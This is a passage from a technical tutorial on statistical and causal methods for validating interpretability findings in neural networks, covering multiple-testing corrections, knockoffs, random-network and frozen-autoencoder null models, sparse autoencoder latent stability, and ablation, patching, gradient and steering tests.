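Shuffling the labels is another way to deal with correlated units. The researcher randomly reassigns the "contract" and "other" labels among the passages, repeats the entire scan, and records the highest score any unit reaches. After 999 shuffles, a unit counts as significant if its real score is higher than at least 95% of those highest scores. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the correlations between units stay the same.

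### Why the best unit does worse on new data

A scan also exaggerates the scores of the units it selects. Suppose 10,000 units respond equally to contracts and other text, so each unit's score is just noise. A single unit rarely scores above 2 standard errors, but the best of the 10,000 will score about 3.9. Its expected score on new data is zero, because it ranked first only by chance.

In small samples, the best noise unit can appear to have a strong effect. With 50 passages in each set, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.2, so the best noise unit would have a d of about 0.8, which counts as large. With 1,000 passages in each set, its d would be only 0.17. Real detectors on the shortlist will usually score lower on new data too, because a detector with a true d of 0.5, for example, is more likely to make the shortlist if chance has raised its measured d to 0.7.

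The remedy is to set aside part of the data as a test set before the scan. The researcher finds and labels candidates on the rest, the discovery set, then tests the shortlist on the test set. It's best to split the data by document, since passages from the same document, such as a lease, share names and phrases. Because the shortlist is tested on separate data, the correction for multiple tests only has to cover those candidates. For 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 rather than 0.000001.

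As with a second corpus, a test set gives an unbiased result only once, so a label rewritten after the test must be tested on new data. Splitting one corpus also protects only against chance findings, because a unit that responds to "hereby" will do equally well on both halves.

### Knockoffs

Setting data aside leaves less for finding candidates. Knockoffs control the false discovery rate while using all the data. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a unit's activations, built to have the same correlations with the other units as the original. The researcher builds it without looking at the concept labels, so it carries no information about the concept beyond what the original units carry. If a unit is no more useful than its knockoff for predicting the concept, the comparison gives no evidence that the unit carries information about the concept that the other units lack.

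Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The concept was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. From 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences and made a knockoff of each. A classifier then learned to predict sentiment from all 1,024 at once, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Each latent's statistic is

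W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent carries no signal of its own, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many false hits lie at or above t. The method uses the lowest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

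With q = 0.1, this threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. By the formula, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents encode sentiment and that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. The study does not support the second claim, because a latent for dates or place names could detect them well and still carry no information about sentiment. The method also measures what a latent adds to the others, so it may reject one or both of two latents that carry the same signal. Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading, but negative values are expected for latents without signal.

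The 10% is also an average over many repetitions of the procedure, and the share of false hits among these particular 129 could be higher. Even the average depends on modeling the distribution of the latents' activations well. Enkhbayar approximated the activations with bell curves, although SAE latents are typically zero on most inputs and occasionally large. The selected latents had 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rejected ones, but this is weak evidence because Enkhbayar selected them for having a high W. A test on new sentences would be more informative.

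### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis, which tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for their number, found some where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after one.

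A classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the activations do contain information that predicts sentiment. A network with random weights still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, and averaging over a sentence preserves some record of which words it contained. The classifier can use that record to learn that "wonderful" indicates positive sentiment, even though the network was never trained.

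A better test compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers ran the same analysis on 100 versions of BERT with different random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of the 100 random networks had matched the trained network, p would be 4 / 101, or about 0.04. The trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

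The third experiment shows more clearly what training contributes. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token in the model, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings. By the last layers, the trained network was clearly ahead of the random ones. A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited those layers with much information that was already in the embeddings.

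Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Averaging activations over a sentence favours information that individual words supply, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes that people often group together as "fragility":

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher did not correct for multiple tests.
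- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a unit fires on both contracts and recipes and the researcher allows only one short phrase as a label.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, for instance because either of two pathways would be enough to produce the output.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher shows that a classifier can read sentiment from a layer and concludes that the network computes sentiment there.

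Larger samples and corrections reduce estimation error, and null models help detect many mismatches between what was measured and what is claimed. Neither removes non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several explanations. The paper considers this the deepest of the four problems and recommends reporting all of the explanations instead of picking one.

### Choosing a null model

A network with random weights is only one null model. Others remove less of the trained network's structure, and each tests a different hypothesis, so researchers need to report which they used.

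| Null model | What it removes | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | The link between the inputs and the concept | Could a match this good arise by chance? |
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Learned processing after the embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
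| One block of layers random | What that block learned | Does the result depend on this part of the network? |
| Randomly rotated activations | The particular directions, but not the distances between inputs | Is this unit special, or would a random direction do? |
| Partly trained network | The later stages of training | When during training does the pattern appear? |

A neuron labelled "legal contracts" should at least be tested against shuffled labels. It is also worth comparing the neuron with directions from a random rotation of the layer's activations, because annotators who read the top-activating sentences in BERT found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. But rotation is useless as a comparison for a classifier that can freely combine all the activations in a layer, because it removes no information that the classifier could use.

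Shuffles and rotations take little compute because they reuse recorded activations. Twenty are enough to reach p = 1/21, just under 0.05, for a single unit, but thousands of separate tests need more. Random networks take more compute when the units are SAE latents, because each network needs its own SAE.

### Label scores for random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by training SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random embedding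 for every occurrence of every token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, they gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the trained versions scored higher than the random ones. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

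Latents in the trained and random models had similar scores but responded to different things. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not increase, so many latents fired on only one token or a few. A label such as "the word 'percent'" is easy to write and check, so it scores highly whether or not the network has learned anything.

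It is less surprising that a random network has such latents once one considers how it treats its inputs. Suppose an input is a sum of two directions, x = 2a + 3b, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix M. The result is

Mx = 2(Ma) + 3(Mb)

The layer has changed the directions but kept the strengths 2 and 3. If a occurs whenever the text contains "percent", then Ma does too, and an SAE can find it. Real layers also apply non-linear functions, which complicates this. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may add to it, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Either way, many of the latents in a random network correctly describe the text but don't describe anything the network learned to compute.

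The outcome of this test also depends on the inputs. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. This may be because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, depends on the whole position and doesn't correspond to any single token.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

Another kind of null model keeps the trained network but prevents the SAE from learning properly. An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder determines when each latent fires, and the decoder contains the latents' output directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted versions:

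- Frozen decoder: the output directions keep their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each output direction can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these restricted SAEs with fully trained SAEs of about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The best restricted version scored 0.87 for its labels, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing, which uses the latents to change one fact about a subject and leave others alone. They conclude that good scores on these metrics don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

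The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these scores, because each score is for the restricted version that did best on that metric. The table shows all the versions for one SAE design.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
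| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers and two designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, although each comparison used only three training runs. The trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30.

Scores also need to be compared with what guessing or doing nothing would produce. Guessing gives 0.5 on both the label test and the probing test. The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing test therefore barely distinguished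 the two SAEs on that layer.

The soft-frozen version, which came closest overall, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept found in training. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of containing any given true direction, which is correct for an exact match. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires, which is what the labels describe. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. Label scores therefore do seem to reflect some learning, although they can't show how much.

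### A test with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs matched the data in both the total number of latents and the number active per data point.

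When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them found 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for other ways of reconstructing the data.

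In a more realistic setting, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If the features those three recovered were exactly the most common 8%, they would account for about 55% of all feature occurrences in the data, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct the data fairly well.

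The frozen versions of TopK were again competitive on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple artificial data. This doesn't quite follow, because if the metrics can't distinguish good SAEs from restricted ones, they also can't show that TopK has lost its advantage. TopK also came first on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. But real networks may not be built from a fixed list of directions, so recovery rates on either benchmark don't measure what share of a language model's features an SAE finds.

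### When a null model scores well

A high score from a null model shows that the metric is weak evidence, but it doesn't settle whether any particular feature is real. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say this about their own results. Similarly, if people who never took a course do as well on its exam as those who did, the exam is a poor measure of what the course taught, but the students may still have learned something.

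How much a result from a random network matters also depends on the claim. Suppose a random network has a unit that fires on contracts because it responds to a mixture of common legal words. If that unit passes the tests on other corpora and wordings, it is a contract detector, even though training did not produce it. Finding it would undermine only the further claim that the trained network has learned to recognise contracts.

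To support that further claim, a researcher could, for example, find the best contract unit in each of 20 random networks and measure how well it keeps firing on contracts rewritten without their usual vocabulary. If the trained network's unit does better than all 20, p is 1/21. The search has to be equally thorough in every network, because comparing the best of 50,000 trained units with one arbitrary unit from a random network would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

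### Different random starts

SAE training begins with random weights, so researchers can also check whether a latent reappears when they retrain from different ones. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents without a counterpart had lower label scores on average, but some scored very well, so a good label doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same latent. For example, one latent labelled as firing on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language scored 0.91 but had no close match in the second SAE.

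In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and their labels were more likely to mention word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

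Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they were not simply noise. Two sets of directions can cover the same region even if no direction in one set matches a direction in the other. In an artificial test, features that all lay in one plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. If a latent for contracts fails to reappear, the network may still represent contracts, but the researcher has less reason to treat that direction as one of the network's own units.

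The same team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Label scores could still be high, but few latents were stable. In this case, reappearance therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones, while label scores might not.

The share of stable latents depends heavily on the SAE's design. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three starts and varied how many latents could be active at once. About 64% of latents appeared in all three SAEs when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. At 256, most latents hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the others were stable. Older SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty are more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of the latents in these older SAEs were stable, although the SAEs reconstructed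 the activations less accurately.

Lim and colleagues used null models to check that their matches were real. When they randomly rotated one SAE's directions, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens. Their typical correlation was 0.90 when the limit was 64 or 128, while the next-best match had a correlation close to zero. A researcher can test a candidate contract latent by finding the latent with the closest direction in a second SAE and checking whether it fires on the same contracts.

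The SAEs in all three studies were trained on the same data in the same order, so their agreement may be higher than it would be with different data. Agreement also cannot rule out errors that every training run shares, such as a latent that responds to the word "hereby" but is labeled "legal contracts" each time it reappears.

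## Testing whether a feature affects the output

Suppose a small network has two units, a and b, whose activations are equal on every natural input. The network's output is b's activation, and a has no outgoing connection. In a corpus scan, both units predict the output perfectly. They also do equally well on new corpora, paraphrases and every other test described so far, because those tests only measure when a unit fires. But setting b to zero reduces the output to zero, and setting a to zero has no effect.

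If their shared label holds up, both units are confirmed detectors, but only b can be a causal feature, because a has no outgoing connection. That is easy to see in a network this small. Nearly every unit in a language model has many outgoing connections, so researchers test how much a unit affects the output by changing its activation and measuring how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and patching

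These interventions all have the same basic form. The researcher runs the network as far as the unit's layer, replaces the unit's activation u with a new value u*, and lets the later layers continue from there. If d is the unit's output direction, the change adds

(u* − u) × d

to the running total that later layers use. For an SAE latent, researchers usually add only this difference, so that whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. The interventions differ in the choice of u*.

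| Intervention | New activation u* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens without the unit's contribution? |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a corpus | What happens if the unit stops varying with the input? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, often a random one | What happens if the unit carries information about the wrong input? |
| Patching | Its value on a deliberately chosen input | Does the unit carry the difference between these two inputs? |
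| Steering | u plus a chosen amount | What can a push in this direction make the network do? |

Suppose the "legal contracts" unit activates at 8 on a lease, 7 on an employment contract and 0 on a recipe, and averages 0.5 over the corpus. While the network processes the lease, zero ablation and patching from the recipe each subtract 8d, and mean ablation subtracts 7.5d. Patching from the employment contract subtracts only d, so most of the contract signal remains. To steer the network towards contracts while it processes the recipe, the researcher might add 8d.

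Zero and mean ablation give similar results here because the unit is usually inactive. For a neuron with an activation near 5 on almost all text, zero ablation would also remove a constant that later layers may depend on, so the output could get worse even if the neuron carried no information about contracts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled for this reason, but prefer patching to both.

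Patching lets the researcher choose which information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component could disrupt the answer because the component represents the landmark, the English language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language. However, patching cannot detect components that respond to both prompts in the same way.

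The result also depends on how the output is measured. Adding 2 to a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 0.2% only to 1.5%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. However, an edit that damages the model may lower the incorrect answer's logit and so look like an improvement. They recommend checking both logits and using several measures.

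### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can test whether a unit's usual value is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. To test necessity, a researcher replaces the unit's value on a lease with its value on a recipe and checks whether the model stops producing legal language. To test sufficiency, the researcher puts the lease's value into the recipe and checks whether legal language appears. A unit can pass one test and fail the other, as the table shows for a unit a and three ways of producing a behaviour.

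| The behaviour requires | Removing a's signal | Installing a's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | Behaviour stops | No change |
| Either a or b | No change | Behaviour appears |
| Only b | No change | No change |

A researcher who runs only the removal test can't distinguish a unit with a working substitute from one with no effect. The installation test alone misses units that affect the output only in combination with another unit.

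A unit can pass the installation test even if the model normally needs earlier components to produce the output. In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Installing that neuron's value in a prompt of random words is enough to produce "Prize", because the value already reflects what the earlier components did.

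Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, turn the two tests into fractions. They start with matched pairs of inputs that differ in how often the model shows some behaviour, and call this difference the natural gap:

installation = (rise when the low input gets the high input's value) / natural gap

removal = (fall when the high input gets the low input's value) / natural gap

For example, suppose a model declines to answer 70% of questions about obscure people and 30% of questions about famous ones, a gap of 40 points. If installing the unit's value from the obscure questions raises the rate for famous people from 30% to 34%, the installation fraction is 4 / 40 = 0.1. If removal lowers the rate for obscure people from 70% to 50%, the removal fraction is 20 / 40 = 0.5.

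Che and Li tested several published or newly fitted representations. One was a set of 147 latents in the small model Pythia-70M for whether a subject is singular or plural. The others concerned whether a model recognises a person, film, city or song, and for these the behaviour tested was declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

| Representation | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Singular/plural latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
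| Known/unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known/unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| "Unknown entity" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The singular/plural latents were close to both necessary and sufficient. The Llama direction was nearly sufficient, but removing its signal at the one token tested had little effect. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect. The single Gemma latent had little effect in either test, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. Yet strong steering with the same latent had made the model decline 79% of unknown-entity questions, up from 33%. Steering therefore shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it to produce that behaviour.

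### Why activation statistics cannot settle the question

In the toy network, no amount of scanning could have distinguished a from b. To see why, suppose a researcher does not know how the output depends on the two units and considers the formula

output = b + c × (a − b)

Since a equals b on every natural input, the second term is always zero and the output is b, whatever the value of c. But if the researcher raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged, the output changes by c. The scan results are equally consistent with c = 0, c = 1 and c = −50, so the researcher can't use them to determine the size or sign of the effect.

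In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Natural inputs reveal the output only for combinations of activations that those inputs produce. Two networks can therefore have the same activations and outputs on every natural input, yet respond completely differently to an intervention that moves the activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary. Correlations, differences between averages and classifier weights will be identical for the two networks, because researchers compute them from natural activations and outputs.

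The theorem applies only to edits that are at least partly outside the natural variation. In Guo and colleagues' data, nearly all of a typical steering edit was outside it, partly because they analysed prompts in groups of eleven or fewer. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, and the activations had far more dimensions. Larger samples would cover more directions and narrow the range of possible effects. Even then, a slope fitted across prompts can differ from the effect of an edit, for instance if the output depends nonlinearly on the activations.

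### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Researchers who have the network's weights don't need to infer an effect from correlations. They can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes slightly. Guo and colleagues define the first-order effect of an intervention as

α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the toy network, the gradient is (0, 1), because the output ignores a and rises one for one with b. An edit that raises a by 1 is (1, 0), so its effect is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The same edit to b has an effect of 1. One backward pass through the network, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradient for every unit on a prompt.

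The change in a latent has to be multiplied by the output's sensitivity on each prompt before averaging across prompts. Suppose a latent's activations on three prompts are 4, 0 and 2, and the output's sensitivity to the latent is 0.1, 0.5 and −0.05. Zero ablation changes the latent by −4, 0 and −2, so the estimated effects are −0.4, 0 and 0.1, with an average of −0.1. Multiplying the average change, −2, by the average sensitivity, 0.18, would wrongly give about −0.37, because the output is most sensitive on the prompt where the latent is inactive. Guo and colleagues found that a difference of this kind between the two results was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the latents they ablated, depending on the model.

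In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked the latents by how much each one's activation contributes to predicting the output. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. In units of the usual variation in the answer's log-probability, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

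Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to have done better. It was the only case that qualified. The effect was also much smaller on similar prompts, where ablating the same latent raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629.

The stronger evidence comes from thousands of ablations of single latents in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. In 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating the latent would raise or lower the answer's probability. A linear probe, which predicted the output from the latent's activation at the final token, was right in 17% to 35% of cases.

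Random guessing would be right half the time, so the probe's score needs explaining. Many latents fire earlier in the prompt but not at the final token. The probe predicts that ablating such a latent changes nothing, and Guo and colleagues counted that prediction as wrong, which put the probe at a disadvantage. When they gave probes each latent's average activation over the whole prompt, almost all of these zero predictions disappeared. The new probes still overstated the first-order effects, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and often predicted the wrong sign.

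Gradients predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. The correlation between predicted and real effects was above 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

A gradient is also only a local estimate. Suppose an output equals u − 3 when a unit's activation u is above 3, and zero otherwise. At u = 5 the slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that ablating the unit (setting u to zero) will lower the output by 5, but the output falls only from 2 to 0. At u = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient predicts that steering will have no effect, but adding 4 to u raises the output from 0 to 3.

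Guo and colleagues measured how gradient estimates of steering effects lose accuracy as the edits get larger. For tiny edits, the estimates were almost exact. When the edit equaled a latent's highest natural activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the latents chosen by the statistical ranking. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for 65% to 74%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified the latent with the strongest steering response in all 28 for tiny edits, 16 at the highest natural activation, and 5 at five times that activation, compared with about 3 expected from guessing.

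Using gradients to decide which units to test takes little compute, but it doesn't replace testing them. Sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the original statistical ranking in 23 of the 28, but this advantage was not statistically reliable overall.

### Patching neurons by their GPT-4 labels

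*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported an early test of this kind, using GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It checked both when the neurons fired and whether changing them had the effects that the labels implied. The researchers chose tasks whose answers depend on a labelled concept. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This prediction is demanding because merely damaging the model is unlikely to produce exactly that answer.

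For each task, the researchers confirmed that the model answered at least 30 versions of the prompt correctly, then formed 256 random pairs of prompts. They measured the share of pairs in which patching produced the other prompt's answer. The concepts included numbers, verbs, places, names and times. Labels related to these concepts covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of all labeled neurons. The researchers patched between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons. They chose these neurons by GPT-4's label scores for the concept, by how selectively the neurons fired on the concept's words, or at random.

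Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better, but still far worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that 20% is still more than 1,000 of the layer's 6,400 neurons. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

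Selection by activation worked well here. This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, who proved only that activation statistics cannot guarantee an effect on the output. Such statistics can still be a good way to find candidates, especially in the first layer, where neurons are closely tied to the input words.

The failure of single-neuron patches is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because a patch counted as a success only if it changed the model's top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures can hide real contributions. If a hundred neurons each contribute 1% of the effect needed to change the answer from "2024" to "2001", patching any one of them will leave the answer at "2024". Measuring the difference between the logits for "2001" and "2024" would have shown whether single neurons had small effects in the predicted direction.

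Labels have also improved since 2023. In Goodfire's simulation test, the labels for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B captured much of what the rest of the network uses from a neuron.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A unit can respond to a concept without making the model produce text about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes these two roles with two scores for SAE latents. Both scores start with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to a latent's output direction. This lists the tokens the latent would promote if no later layer changed its contribution, and Arad and colleagues kept the top twenty.

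The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly increased the latent's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. They calculated

(1 − r / V) × p

before and after the change, where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase. For a token near the top of the ranking, r / V is close to zero, so the score is roughly the rise in probability.

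A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, and its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

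Arad and colleagues scored a hundred random latents from each layer of two Gemma models. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and high output scores appeared mostly in the last third. Few latents scored high on both.

The two roles may overlap more than this suggests, because a low input score is weak evidence that a latent is a poor detector. The score is high only if the latent promotes the same tokens that activate it. A latent that fired on "lessee" and promoted "shall" would score zero, even if it detected contracts perfectly.

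The output score is useful for choosing latents to steer with. Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the listed tokens. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Some improvement was to be expected, because the score and the test used the same list of tokens.

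AxBench is a fairer test. In this benchmark, a language model judges whether a steered answer includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, selecting features by output score raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another (a factor of 1.2). They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their scores with those published in the AxBench paper. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

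Later work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour was not the best way to choose latents for steering.

### A latent in the right direction that never fires

Causal tests are easiest to interpret in an artificial network whose features the researcher knows. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight numbers and reconstruct them. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight numbers, and counted a feature as located if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction.

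In the ablation test, Bal ran inputs that contained only one feature, set the matching latent to zero, and divided the fall in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. Bal repeated this for each feature. In the steering test, Bal switched the latent on when the feature was absent and looked for a rise in the feature's output. A large ratio means that the edit mainly affected the intended output. In a well-trained SAE that had located all 22 features, the median ablation ratio was 134 in the final run.

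But for two of the 22, ablation had no effect. The directions matched almost perfectly, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, yet the latents did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature.

Both failures had the same cause. The network had stored pairs of features that rarely occur together as opposite directions, so that d stood for one and −d for the other. The SAE learned a single latent for each pair. Since latents cannot be negative, that latent fired for the first feature and stayed at zero for the second. Ablating it therefore did nothing to the second feature. Forcing it to a negative value added −d and raised the second feature's output strongly, with ratios of 203 and 310. Ablation and steering would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the direction's usefulness.

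Bal also audited a deliberately poor SAE. In the first run, 17 of its 22 best-matching latents (77%) never fired for their features. Most of these 17 were bad matches, and only one had passed the similarity threshold, although the paper's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that had passed it. In the final run, which used different trained weights, 18 features passed the threshold and three of their latents never fired.

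These counts come from one artificial network and a few training runs, so they aren't estimates for language models. Bal's first test on GPT-2 small was also too small to provide an estimate. Of 83 concepts, only seven had a matching latent even at a threshold of 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Still, in language models too, a researcher should check how often a unit fires on the test inputs before ablating it, because ablating a silent unit changes nothing, regardless of what effect its direction has.

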